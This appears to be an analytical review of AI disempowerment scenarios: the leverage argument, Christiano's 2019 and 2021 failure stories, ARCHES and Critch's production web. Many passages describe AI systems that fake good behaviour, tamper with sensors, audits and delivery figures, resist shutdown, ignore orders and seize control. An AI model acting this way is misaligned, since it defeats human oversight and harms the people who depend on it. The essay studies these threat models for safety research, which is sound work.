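| Government's yearly gain or cost | Gains $12,000 | Pays $60,000 |

If an employer had dismissed the couple, they could have looked for another one, but they can't as easily find another state to support them. Suppose the government suspends the dividend of anyone its cameras identify at a protest. If the couple have $10,000 in savings and spend $5,000 a month, their savings will last two months. Most governments can already fine or imprison protesters, but stopping a payment is quicker and needs fewer police. Being able to do so makes repression easier, even if the government rarely uses this power.

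A dividend would also give millions of voters the same reason to defend it. Alaska has tested this on a small scale by paying its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, roughly halved the payment to reduce a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he had the power to do so. Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising much larger payments. Voters could punish a politician for the cut but couldn't reliably reverse it, and in most years since then Alaskans have received less than the old formula would have given them. Most of them also had other income, so they were in a much stronger position than the couple in the example.

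Drago and Laine doubt that the money for a generous universal income would arrive in time. They cite economic modelling which suggests that growth fast enough to pay for it would come only with general-purpose robots, whereas office workers could lose their jobs earlier. Many governments already have large debts. Families used to high salaries might also resent receiving the same payment as everyone else.

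A country with a fund as large as Norway's would probably still pay only its own citizens. Drago and Laine think that even a generous state would struggle to extend a basic income to noncitizens, so a person's living standard could depend heavily on where they were born. Moving to a richer country might also become harder, because one of the main reasons to admit immigrants is the work they do, and that work would be needed less.

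### How one failing safeguard can weaken another

Societies usually rely on several safeguards at once. Governments regulate companies, newspapers criticise governments, and customers can abandon a company that behaves badly. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the economy, culture and the state can correct one another, but point out that the same connections can spread harm. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence governments and public attitudes. Companies that profit from AI could do the same to prevent limits on replacing people with it, then spend the resulting profits on more lobbying.

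Attempts to repair one system can also weaken another. If the state regulates AI-generated media to protect people from manipulation, it gains more control over what they read and say. Giving voters more direct power to restrain the state means that manipulated opinion can do more damage. In both cases people rely more on a safeguard that AI may already be undermining, the state in the first and voters' judgment in the second.

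Nobody has to plan any of this, because companies want profits, states want to keep up with their rivals, and some people in close relationships with AI systems want others to stop disapproving of those relationships. Kulveit and colleagues expect these incentives to grow as AI becomes more useful.

Their examples establish that harm can spread, but not that it will keep growing. This depends on how strongly each loss causes the next. Suppose people lose *a* points of political influence for each point of economic influence they lose, and *b* points of economic influence for each point of political influence. If automation directly costs them 10 points of economic influence, their total economic loss is

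10 / (1 − *ab*),

provided that *ab* is less than 1. With *a* and *b* both at 0.5, the loss is 13.3 points, so the feedback makes things somewhat worse and then stops. With both at 0.9, it is 52.6 points. If *ab* reaches 1, the losses keep feeding each other until people have no influence left to lose.

The feedback can also work in people's favour. If voters respond to losing their jobs by taking more control of the government, so that *a* is −0.5 while *b* stays at 0.5, the total loss is 8 points, less than automation alone would have caused. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how strong any of these effects are. Their call for research on early warning signs of feedback and on tipping points is sensible, since their conclusion depends on the answers.

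### Whether the loss could be reversed

Kulveit and colleagues describe the eventual loss of influence as effectively irreversible. If AI had already weakened votes, strikes and the threat of revolt, a population that noticed the problem late might have no means left to fix it.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers. He argues that these accounts include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would slow it down. He thinks people who feel threatened will organise, and that this could change or even stop the development of AI.

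Jedlička mentions the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. More recent examples include hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to corrupt training data, and the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which sought rules on the use of AI. He thinks today's displaced workers may organise more effectively than earlier ones because many are highly skilled. He also expects resistance from people who work for AI companies or supply them, who could form a well-funded bloc to defend AI.

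Countries would probably not all follow the same path. The European Union has strong traditions of worker protection and regulation, while the Chinese Communist Party can control both the use of AI and public discussion of it. Jedlička therefore thinks a uniform, worldwide loss of influence is unlikely. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before the technology exists.

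His criticism is a persuasive objection to the idea of a smooth, unopposed decline. But Kulveit and colleagues don't say such a decline is inevitable. They write that people can still intervene, and they suggest several ways to do so. They also discuss revolt, though only briefly.

Jedlička's examples are also less encouraging when we consider how much leverage each group had. The Hollywood writers could stop productions because studios still needed scripts from them. The Luddites had much less leverage, and the British government defeated them by sending thousands of troops and making machine-breaking punishable by death. People who wait until AI can do their jobs may be in a position closer to that of the Luddites. Since bargaining power can disappear abruptly, they may not know in advance when they will have waited too long.

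Jedlička concedes that some paths may end in disempowerment, that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order for decades or permanently, and that humanity could still lose control of AI for good. He presents his historical comparisons as illustrations rather than predictions and gives no probabilities. His paper gives some reason to doubt that people would reach the end state without a fight, but little reason to think they could escape once there.

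A country that kept people in charge might help by setting an example for others. But Kulveit and colleagues raise the possibility that countries which give up some of the economic benefits of AI to protect their people could become weaker than those that don't. The most powerful economies might then be the ones whose people had the least influence.

### What the proposed remedies would do

Drago and Laine group their remedies under "avert, diffuse and democratize", by which they mean averting AI catastrophes, spreading AI widely and making institutions more responsive. The proposals include ways to keep people necessary and ways to help those who no longer are.

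| Proposal | Intended result | Effect on leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Better defences against AI-enabled attacks and rogue AI | Governments have less reason to centralise control of AI | Protects it indirectly |
| Tools that make workers more productive | Employers go on needing people | Preserves it for a time |
| AI agents that each work for one person | People earn income through their agents | Restores it if the agent needs its owner |
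| Ban on AI systems owning assets or sitting on boards | Humans remain owners and directors | Preserves it for those humans |
| Campaign finance reform, anti-corruption laws, faster courts | Politicians answer to voters | Strengthens votes |
| Public wealth fund or constitutional right to basic needs | People share in AI profits | Compensates for its loss |

The defences include screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for diseases, and using AI to rewrite insecure software. By preventing a disaster, they could also help people keep their leverage. Drago and Laine fear that governments would use a disaster as an excuse to put AI under the control of a few people, who would then have little need for anyone else.

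Tools for workers come closest to preserving leverage directly. Drago and Laine want developers to build fewer independent agents and more systems that leave planning or judgement to a person. They also suggest AI tutors for people changing jobs, and models that small businesses can adapt to their local knowledge. They admit that these measures would not preserve leverage forever, but think the delay would give people time to acquire wealth and governments time to act.

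Drago and Laine expected to have at least a few years, partly because METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. They calculated that, at that rate, AI would need almost seven years to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. At that pace, the same progress would take about three years. METR measures well-defined software tasks, and Drago and Laine expected AI to take longer to become capable of vaguer work that depends on context.

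In one longer-run scenario, each person has an AI agent that earns money for them, and the state taxes the person rather than the agent. Whether this restores leverage depends on how much the person adds to the agent's earnings. Suppose an agent earns $50,000 a year with its owner's knowledge and judgement, but only $20,000 without them. The owner can withhold $30,000 of value by refusing to help. If the agent would earn $49,000 alone, the owner can withhold just $1,000, and the other $49,000 is income from property. A state could take over such agents and lose almost nothing by excluding their owners.

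A ban on AI systems owning assets would prevent them from replacing humans as legal owners, but it would do little for people who own nothing. Those people would benefit more from campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws, and courts and legislatures that could keep up with a government using AI. Drago and Laine also support "digital advocates", AI systems that represent people's views to policymakers, an idea they take from Kulveit and colleagues. These measures would make votes more effective, but they would not give voters anything new to withhold if a government stopped respecting elections.

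The wealth fund and the right to basic needs would compensate people for lost leverage, but the example of the couple living on the dividend shows how much would still be up to the state. The fund's design could make a considerable difference. Drago and Laine suggest requiring it to distribute a set percentage directly to citizens, which would be harder to cut quietly than a yearly budget item. They also want governments to prepare before people lose their jobs. This is probably the most useful part of the proposal, because people could demand strong legal protection while employers and governments still needed them.

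Their plan therefore relies increasingly on institutions as people's work loses value, but they doubt that institutions can stay reliable without that work. They hope that many more people will own part of the AI economy by then. If that doesn't happen, the plan leaves most people with votes and payments.

Kulveit and colleagues propose another way to keep people necessary, by requiring human oversight of critical decisions and using taxes on AI to subsidise human work in important sectors. A law that only humans may command police units, for example, would preserve a human commander's power to refuse an order. But if human commanders made a police force 5% more expensive, every government would have a reason to weaken the rule, and a stronger reason if the cost were higher. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, and think they would work much less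 well without agreement between countries.

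## Proxy-optimization stories: Christiano in 2019 and 2021

In 2019, six years before *Gradual Disempowerment*, Christiano described a failure similar to police units ignoring their human commanders. A law that only humans may command the units would not protect anyone in that case. Like the 2025 works, his stories end with people unable to influence what happens to them. They anticipate the leverage argument only if people lose that influence because institutions have stopped needing them.

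### Part I: getting what we can measure

*What failure looks like* begins with the example of persuading a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice. A campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob and search for something that will win him over. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Machine learning improves a system by trying many variations and keeping those that score well, so it is better suited to persuading Bob than to advising him. Christiano expects it to widen the existing gap between how well people can achieve goals that are easy to measure, such as reported life satisfaction, and goals that are hard to measure, such as actually living a good life.

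He traces this gap through four areas of society:

| Area | What the systems aim for | What they eventually do |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Profit | Manipulate customers, capture regulators, extort and steal |
| Investment | Investors' belief that their money is having an effect | Surround investors with advisers who mislead them about it |
| Law enforcement | Fewer complaints and a greater sense of security | Hide failures, suppress complaints and coerce citizens |
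| Legislation | The appearance of solving problems | Make it harder for people to see the problems |

People notice the early failures and correct them by improving the measures and restricting the worst abuses. As society becomes more complex, the corrections become too difficult for human reasoning, so people hand that job to AI systems as well. Those systems also learn by trial and error and pursue something measurable. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing simple goals oppose anyone who attempts a large reform.

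There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Many people vaguely sense it, but their reform movements aim at the wrong targets. Intellectuals disagree, partly because people do get richer for a while and partly because what the AI systems do looks a lot like ordinary corporate lobbying. By the end, people have no real ability to influence where society is going.

In the comments, Tobias Baumann asked why AI would make this worse, since human organisations already chase what is easy to measure. Christiano replied that machine learning is largely trying things and doing more of what works, though he agreed that advanced AI need not always work this way. Rohin Shah expected people to solve Part I by default, because they could use AI to improve their own reasoning. These comments treat Part I as a problem of measurement and understanding. Better reasoning would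 be a poor answer to the leverage argument, since it wouldn't make people harder to replace at work.

### Part II: behaving well until it stops paying

Part II concerns AI systems that seek influence. Training searches through a huge number of ways a system could think and act, and some of these may involve trying to gain influence. Such a system would do well in training, because people use systems that perform well and give them more responsibility. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems, but thought it very plausible that it would do so by default.

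Christiano is worried because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while few match what its developers intend. But he also sees reason for hope, because training works through small changes, so a system might acquire roughly the right goals before it was clever enough to fake them.

Once influence-seeking systems exist, they will be hard to remove. If a company gives more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Human inspectors can't catch a system that outthinks them, so the inspections need AI too, and the inspecting systems may also seek influence.

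At first these systems make money for their owners and give sensible policy advice. Occasionally one fails visibly, as when an automated company runs off with the money, or a law enforcement system begins seizing resources and resists being shut down. If society handles the small failures well, it may never have a medium-sized one that frightens people into acting.

Once people can no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, influence-seeking systems have more to gain from the resulting chaos than from continuing to behave well. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might start the collapse, as some systems fail and disrupt others.

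Christiano adds a version with no obvious catastrophe. The police, the civil service and the army become so automated that their leaders depend on a complicated system. One day military leaders give an order and the machines ignore it. The leaders try to respond, but their response runs into the same problem.

### The 2021 story: good news until the end

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* describes AI systems that keep pursuing what people trained them to achieve, which is for things to look good to the people checking them. None of the systems has hidden ambitions. "Outer" in the title roughly means that the fault lies in the goal people trained them to pursue.

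AI starts by running factories, warehouses and shipping, and soon designs robots and new AI systems. Investors fear missing out, and the American defence establishment wants the boom to move as fast at home as in China. Before long, humans can no longer judge a factory design or an argument for an investment, so they judge by results. Shareholders get their money, consumers like the products, and American cities survive in elaborate war games.

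Some of the results turn out to be false. An AI financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report earnings that don't exist. In one war game, defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages coming out of it are reassuring. People fix these faults by penalising systems for any fraud discovered later, adding cameras and satellites, and auditing the auditors. The fixes work, and the machines learn to avoid anything that would look suspicious a year later.

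Meanwhile, automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. Chief executives decide what to delegate and get their talking points from AI assistants. Academics study machines that they no longer help to design. When drones become capable of anonymous attacks, governments introduce surveillance and record-keeping that make somebody accountable for the damage. No human understands how this works, but people stay safe, have beautiful new homes and excellent AI tutors, and are "healthier and happier in every way they can measure".

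For a while people can still shut down the automated economy, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. Some AI watchdogs warn of hidden dangers, but a watchdog trained to find frightening stories can always produce one, so people stop listening. Inspectors who take a factory apart find machinery they can't understand and have to ask another AI system whether it makes widgets or weapons.

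Eventually the machines take over the sensors. They insert security flaws, seize data centres and replace the training data with images of perfect news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, leaving humans dead or powerless while every report is excellent.

Carl Shulman raised this possibility in 2019, when he asked whether the AI systems in Part I would tamper with the cameras people used to check on them. Christiano thought people could prevent this for a long time, though not forever. The 2021 story follows a society that does so for as long as it can.

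### Deceiving people and not needing them

The companies in Part I profit by deceiving consumers, and the legislation is designed to look helpful to constituents. These deceptions would achieve little if consumers had no money and constituents had no votes. Drago and Laine predict something close to the opposite, that businesses selling to the public will fade away because the public has lost its wages.

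The difference is clearer in the strike example, where half the workers demand something that would cost the ruler 25. Suppose the ruler can instead send out false reports that convince the workers they have already won. The ruler should be willing to pay no more for this deception than it saves.

| Income that depends on people | What happens if workers know the truth | Most the ruler would pay to deceive them |
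|---|---|---|
| 80 | The ruler concedes, at a cost of 25 | 25 |
| 20 | The ruler refuses and loses 10 in the strike | 10 |
| 0 | The ruler refuses and loses nothing | 0 |

A large effort to deceive people is therefore some evidence that those people still have leverage, or would if they knew the truth. This is the main reason to think lost leverage doesn't cause the harm in Part I.

The inference has limits, though. A ruler lies to gain something, but an AI system may pursue approval simply because people trained it to, so it could keep producing good news for a population that had nothing left to withhold. This is a problem for applying the argument to the 2021 story, where the machines optimize for reports whether or not anyone needs the people reading them. Extortion and theft, which Part I also mentions, require victims who have property but don't depend on their approval.

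In Christiano's 2021 story, people contribute very little to the automated economy, yet they live better than ever for most of it. They have lost most of their leverage as workers but kept the benefits, because the machines still aim to satisfy them. If this were a forecast, it would count against the last step of the leverage argument, from losing leverage to losing its benefits. But it is a story about an unusually competent society, and Christiano doesn't explain who pays for the homes and tutors or why they go on paying.

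To apply the test, suppose that the AI is as Christiano describes it but that only humans can run power stations. In Part I, the power workers could threaten to cut off the electricity, but they would need to know what to demand, and their news, advice and crime figures would all come from systems that mislead them. They might strike over an imaginary problem, or return to work in exchange for a solution that existed only in the statistics. In the 2021 story, they would see little reason to strike while every measure was improving, and they might never see one once machines controlled the sensors.

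The machines in the 2021 story would have a reason to keep the power workers alive. Being needed might therefore save people's lives, but it would not keep them in control.

A stronger argument for finding the link in Part I is that some lies are hard to sustain when people's work is needed. If the police hide a crime wave in a city full of essential workers, some of those workers will be too hurt or frightened to come to work, and output will fall even if the official crime figures stay low. If the residents did no essential work, there would be no such drop in output to warn that something was wrong. Automation could therefore help explain why the deception lasts.

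However, this would correct only harms that reduce output. Bob might be fit for work and still be wrong about whether Alice would improve society. Part I is mainly about people losing their ability to understand and steer society, which could happen even if they all had jobs. The link is not a cause in either Part I or the 2021 story, for companies or for states.

### Passages that seem to support the leverage reading

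Four passages in these stories sound more like the leverage argument. In Part I, Christiano writes that human reasoning will become weaker and weaker compared with reasoning that improves by trial and error. Institutions that use less human thinking do rely less on people, but the thinking he has in mind is people discussing what future they want, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call explicit alignment. The harm comes when superior reasoning is used to manipulate people, and it doesn't have to be used that way, since an AI adviser could be far cleverer than Bob and still tell him the truth about Alice.

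He also writes that states that slow down will quickly fall behind, both economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues make a very similar point about countries that limit AI to protect their people. This passage is also about institutions, since competition rewards states for relying less on human judgement. But in Christiano's story, competition explains why a country can't easily opt out, not why the police lie about crime or advisers mislead investors. A cautious state could also fall behind rivals that still needed millions of workers, if those rivals got more done with AI.

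The passage in Part II about changed incentives has almost the same structure as the leverage argument. In both, an actor serves people while that is useful to it and then stops. But Christiano is describing influence-seeking AI systems, which stop behaving as intended "since their incentives have changed", while the leverage argument is about institutions that no longer need people.

People have some leverage over these systems at first because they can refuse to use them or shut them down, but this leverage doesn't come from people's work. The owner of a company with no human employees would have it, even though a million unemployed people outside the company might not. The systems behave because misbehaving could get them replaced, much as the elites in Acemoglu and Robinson's model share power because they fear revolution.

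Richard Ngo questioned whether incentives would change in this way. He argued that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to police one another. As an analogy, he said that world leaders could probably cause a disaster if they all launched coups at once, but that this doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai replied that a catastrophe might be a faster or safer way for AI systems to gain influence, especially if they expected humans to reclaim what they had lost. He added that the systems might also seize resources that humans still owned. He compared this to China's warlord era, when many military commanders took power without close coordination. Ngo accepted that coordination would be fairly easy if each system were as powerful as a country, but thought it would be difficult if they were more like companies.

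None of the arguments in this exchange depend on whether people still have jobs. Dai's suggestion that AI systems might seize human property even assumes that people still own a good deal of it.

The passage about ignored orders is the hardest to classify. Kulveit and colleagues fear an automated army that makes the ruler stronger because it obeys. Christiano instead describes AI systems that ignore orders once they no longer need to behave, so the ruler loses power along with everyone else.

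"Absent" is the better grade for Part II in both its economic and political versions, though with less confidence for the political one. The machines' aims cause the failure, since an equally automated army with loyal machines would have followed the order. Replacing soldiers does make the failure harder to reverse, because human crews could have refused to refuel or rearm machines that ignored orders. A reader could reasonably call this an implicit political link. But the machines might have deceived those crews or forced them to work, as armed lords forced serfs.

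### What Christiano thought drove the outcome

In the comments under *What failure looks like*, Wei Dai listed several other ways AI could go badly, including economies controlled by a single AI because AI systems can coordinate or merge more easily than human organisations. Christiano called this a risk factor that would make his own scenarios worse. He was trying to explain what would happen if people failed to solve intent alignment, and he said that AI would bring many other risks.

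He also thought Part I gave a misleading impression of how long its world would last, because AI systems might take over by force perhaps a year or so after things went badly wrong. He concentrated on the earlier period because people could still have prevented the disaster then. In a later clarification, which a reader quoted under the post, he called misaligned power-seeking the main way the problem gets "locked in".

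Daniel Filan asked Christiano about these risks at length in December 2021, on the AI safety podcast AXRP. Christiano expected AI to replace human labour. He thought there was a 5–10% chance that within ten years AI would do most of what people do, but much faster, and then take over most jobs. He put the chance at about 25% within 20 years and about 50% within 40. He expected one to five years to pass between AI that doubled human productivity and AI that made human work essentially obsolete.

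Christiano's account therefore included the third link of the leverage argument, that AI removes the need for people's work, and he gave it fairly specific dates. But when Filan asked how misaligned AI could be so much worse than a bad employee, Christiano said the comparison was quite good, except that there might be ten bad employees for every human. He thought that if systems with different goals from people did almost all the work, the systems' goals would probably prevail.

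Like the leverage argument, this view treats doing society's work as a source of power. But for Christiano, the danger depends on the goals of the AI systems doing that work. If the systems had the same goals as their human operators, the operators would benefit from the systems' power. Drago and Laine would ask who those operators were and why they would share that benefit with anyone else.

Christiano also explained how an AI system could learn to pursue the wrong goal. Suppose a company trains a system to run a warehouse, using delivery figures sent back to a data centre. The system might learn to aim for good figures instead of actual deliveries, and so tamper with the figures. If people catch it and add the incident to its training as an example of bad behaviour, it might learn to focus on deliveries. But it might instead learn to keep news of any further tampering from reaching the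 data centre.

People could mistake that second lesson for success. Christiano compared such a system to an employee who cares only about getting a good performance review. A manager who checks the work after a month as well as after a week will catch more cheating, and the employee will do plenty of useful work in the meantime. Each longer check fixes every problem anyone has seen so far, but it leaves the possibility that all the systems will one day deceive people permanently or take control of the reviews, as happens at the end of the 2021 story.

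A second possibility, which he considered much more speculative, is that a system might acquire some unrelated goal, such as making paperclips. It would then perform well so that developers would build more systems like it. The scenario in Part II depends on systems of this kind.

Christiano thought the most likely failure would be fairly quiet. He imagined a very rich person with plenty of property and formal authority whose subordinates don't do what they are told. Nothing ever seems to happen, and nobody can be held responsible. In the world of *The Intelligence Curse*, by contrast, the rich are the people who can still get things done.

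Christiano also discussed other dangers with Filan. One was that AI would speed up history, so that conflicts that might have taken centuries to develop would arrive within a few years. Another, which frightened him more, was that AI would change how people think and talk to one another until society settled on values that people today would reject. Neither danger requires institutions to stop needing people. Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* again starts with numerous, fast and expert AI systems making the world difficult for humans to understand.

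### What would fix the stories

Better oversight would help a lot with the problem described in Part I. If people had AI systems that honestly helped them reason, they could see when the crime figures were false and choose better measures. In the 2021 story, an honest watchdog would explain how the machines might corrupt the sensors and how people could stop them. Christiano thought a slower version of that story would be much less frightening, because people would have more time to solve these problems.

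Intent alignment would address the cause more directly. Advisers would tell the investors where their money had gone, the police system would try to prevent crime, and the army would carry out its orders. The influence-seeking systems in Part II would not arise.

None of this would make people necessary. Suppose the ruler in the strike example has perfectly honest and obedient machines, and none of the ruler's income depends on people. The workers receive accurate news that the ruler is about to close their hospital, and they can organise a strike without interference. The ruler loses no income from the strike, and the hospital closes. Honest information could help people a great deal while their work still mattered, because it helps them use whatever leverage they have, but it can't replace leverage they have lost.

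Alignment would also help some people more than others. The investors in Part I own profitable companies but can't get their advisers to do what they want. Loyal advisers would give them back control of their money, and alignment would likewise give the military leaders back control of their army. A family with no shares and no position in government would benefit only if the people in charge cared about its interests or still had to take them into account.

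One possible remedy for both problems is to keep enough trained people to run power stations, hospitals and supply lines by hand. Christiano writes that people could hardly withstand a widespread automation failure without a large effort to reduce their dependence on machines, which he expected might be very expensive. Trained staff would make such a failure easier to survive, and if they did some of this work in normal times, they would also keep some bargaining power. But if the machines were reliable and well aligned, the expense would look pointless, and governments would lose a good reason to keep employing them.

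## Self-sufficient machine economies: ARCHES in 2020 and the production web in 2021

Reliable machines could also make human customers unnecessary, if automated companies bought everything they needed from one another. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described such an economy in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), five years before Critch wrote about the production web. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and one of its batteries powers a car that takes a child to soccer practice.

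He then replaces everyone involved. An algorithm designs the batteries, robots build them, software manages the company and an automated fund owns it. The batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Each change makes financial sense, but by the end the company has no connection with anything a person wants.

A self-sufficient machine economy could in principle consist of two companies. One makes mining robots and trades them for steel, and the other uses the robots to produce steel and trades it for more robots. They could keep trading and expanding even if nobody else had a use for either product.

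Alexander wasn't sure this could happen. The first companies have to sell to people, and later companies sell to those companies, so every chain of customers should end with a person, as should every chain of investors. Since nobody would gain by paying for a closed loop, he thought one could form only by accident, perhaps through gradual drift. For example, if a hundred companies stand between a mine and the people it ultimately serves, and each passes on 99% of what its customers want, only about 37% of what people wanted would affect what the mine does.

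The economic version of the leverage argument is implicit in the closed loop. The two companies can ignore people because they need nothing from them. If only human electricians could keep the mine running, the companies would have to offer the electricians something they wanted, and part of the economy would serve people again.

Most of the harm in the essay comes instead from automated companies pursuing shareholder value so literally that they might pave over the Amazon, or even kill their own shareholders. Alexander also thinks governments would struggle to regulate these companies, because a company that exists only as software and takes payment in cryptocurrency has no office to close. Voters lose influence because their government can't control the companies, so the essay doesn't contain the political version of the argument, in which the government no longer needs voters.

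He didn't expect this future, because he thought superintelligent AI would probably arrive before anyone could build a whole economy around it.

### ARCHES: no power to bid

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Critch and Krueger (2020), describes a similar economy as a route to human extinction. They call this route risk type 2b, "economic displacement of humans", and define it as a situation in which most people have "no power to bid for the continued preservation of the human species".

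People who lose their income could be outbid for resources they need. Suppose a town would pay up to 30 a year to keep its river clean, and a chemical company would pay 20 to dump waste in it. If the river goes to the highest bidder, the town keeps it clean. But if the townspeople lose their wages and can raise only 5, the company gets the river, even though people need the water as much as before.

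Critch and Krueger describe how the risk could develop:

1. AI systems gradually replace workers, until machines do most of the trading and consuming.
2. Autonomous companies outcompete human institutions. Idealists might set up some of these companies to make finance or supply chains more efficient or transparent.
3. The companies expand into mining, oil drilling and forestry, and so supply one another with raw materials.
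4. Some combination of them becomes able to maintain and expand an economy without people, and humanity loses its "trade leverage" over them.
5. The machine economy uses up resources or produces waste on a scale that people can't survive.

ARCHES describes the first step as bleak but not yet a threat to human survival. The fourth step could make the machine economy "prepotent", the paper's term for AI that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that people couldn't stop even if everyone agreed to try. ARCHES credits this idea to Alan Turing, but the passage it quotes is about machines that outstrip people's abilities and sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and doesn't mention trade.

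The fifth step depends on what Critch and Krueger call human fragility. People need oxygen, liquid water, complex food and a narrow range of temperatures, whereas machines can already work under the ocean and on Mars. They argue that most large changes to the planet would therefore be dangerous for people but not for machines. They compare an arbitrary prepotent AI to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. The comparison seems too pessimistic for an economy that grows out of human businesses and begins under human environmental laws. Critch and Krueger don't estimate how likely people would be to survive.

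They do allow for one way to avoid this outcome. The leading companies could coordinate to provide, or at least permit, something like welfare and environmental protection, "for reasons not driven by the humans' economic output". Coordination matters because a company that protected people on its own would bear costs its competitors avoided.

This condition makes the economic version explicit. People lose their leverage because companies can do without them, and after that only some other motive could protect them. ARCHES leaves out the political version, since its section on type 2b doesn't discuss what governments need from their citizens. If "human institutions" includes governments, the companies have replaced governments too.

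ARCHES also has a narrower scope than the 2025 works. Critch and Krueger deliberately leave out futures in which people survive without flourishing, which excludes most of what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. ARCHES also describes a separate risk that people might grow physically or mentally weaker once machines do their work. That could happen even to people who still had plenty of leverage, if they used it badly.

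### The production web

Critch's post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* lists Alexander's essay and risk type 2b among its forerunners, and turns the idea into a story with four versions.

In version 1a, technology companies sell software that helps managers make decisions. The managers soon find that it can do nearly all their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin trading with one another, along with new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a production web that needs nothing from outside companies. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all its human workers, who receive very generous retirement packages.

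Each company in the web roughly aims to maximise production in its industry, but its actual goals are hidden in a huge set of numbers that developers tuned during the early software boom to produce good business results. People benefit from plentiful, cheap goods, but even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.

Eventually everyone realises that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are everywhere, well defended and essential for people's basic needs, so nobody can stop the companies. They do less and less that benefits people, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

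Version 1b has the same ending, but software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In 1c, banks automate to keep up with the production web, whereas in 1a the companies abandon banks for digital currencies.

Version 1d takes little more than a year. A company launches a digital currency and releases free software for automated organisations that arrange business deals. There are five of these organisations after 30 days and dozens after 60. By day 150 they have deals with almost every major company, and some run anonymous news sites that leak true information to weaken companies' bargaining positions. One organisation gets rich on the stock market, buys property companies and builds free houses. In the second year, three of the organisations start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories.

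### Why the order of automation doesn't matter

Critch uses the different versions to explain what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The person in front may change several times without affecting where the group eats.

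He also gives a military example, in which two countries threaten each other with annihilation and each builds a system to detect attacks. In one version the system retaliates automatically after a false alarm, and in the other it misinforms human officers, who have orders to retaliate. Everyone dies in both versions because each country relies on threats to deter the other's threats.

Competition plays the same role in the production web, and it pushes towards full automation from any starting point. For example, suppose a deal requires management, engineering and banking, and each takes ten days if people do it or one day if software does.

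| Tasks people still do | Days per deal | Increase in speed from automating one more |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 30 | 1.4 times |
| Any two | 21 | 1.75 times |
| Any one | 12 | 4 times |
| None | 3 | – |

The numbers are the same whichever task goes first. Removing the last human task increases speed the most, so companies have the most to gain from it, however much leverage the task gives the people who do it.

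Critch thinks that responding to the danger probably requires both giving every AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside and reducing the competition that rewards companies for doing so. He also thinks that stopping or fixing one company would achieve little because others would take its place.

One reader who admired the post found its assumption of efficiency unconvincing, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may turn against automation. The order in which jobs are automated could also matter more than Critch suggests before the process is complete. His argument is about where competition leads if nobody interrupts it, but the order affects how easily people could interrupt it. If software replaced engineers first and police officers last, people would have longer to notice the problem and shut the companies down.

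### Whether the companies stop needing people

The best evidence that the production web contains the leverage argument is one sentence near the end of version 1a, repeated in 1c. It begins "With no further need for the companies to appease humans" and then describes fewer and fewer of their activities benefiting humanity. In this account, the companies stop serving people because they no longer need to appease them, so the economic version of the argument seems to be explicit.

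The companies replace their workers fairly early, but people go on enjoying cheap goods long afterwards. The benefits shrink only when people can no longer stop the factories. Until then, the companies mainly needed people's permission to operate, so the benefits were a way to appease people rather than to pay them for their work.

Christiano's influence-seeking AI systems also behave well only while people can still replace them, but his story does not include the leverage argument. In the production web, by contrast, companies can ignore people's objections partly because they no longer need people as workers or customers. If human crews still ran the utilities, they could refuse to supply the factories with electricity. They would also know what to demand, since by this point everyone understands that the companies are dangerous. A strike would hurt people who relied on the web for food,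 and the companies might try to force the crews back to work, but the crews would have a real chance of bargaining for protection.

The economic version therefore counts as explicit in 1a and 1c, and in 1b, which has the same ending. A reader who counts only the claim that human work is no longer needed could reasonably call it implicit. It is implicit in 1d because Critch leaves out the sentence about appeasing people, though the organisations still become able to run without people.

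Losing leverage isn't enough to cause the disaster by itself. The companies must also have goals that don't include people's welfare:

| | Companies still need people | Companies no longer need people |
|---|---|---|
| Companies aim to benefit people | People do well | People do well |
| Companies have other aims | Companies appease people | Companies neglect people |

Only the bottom right cell ends as the story does. Better-aligned companies or continued dependence on people could each prevent that outcome.

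### What governments do in the stories

Governments in these stories are mostly well meaning and ineffective.

| Version | What governments try to do | What stops them |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Audit the companies | Payments in digital currencies leave no paper trail |
| 1c | Demand detailed reports, then look for a way to shut the web down | Countries with looser rules attract the companies, and a shutdown would mean civil war |
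| 1d | Consider opposing the automated organisations | The public is delighted with them, and armed drones visit some of the leaders |

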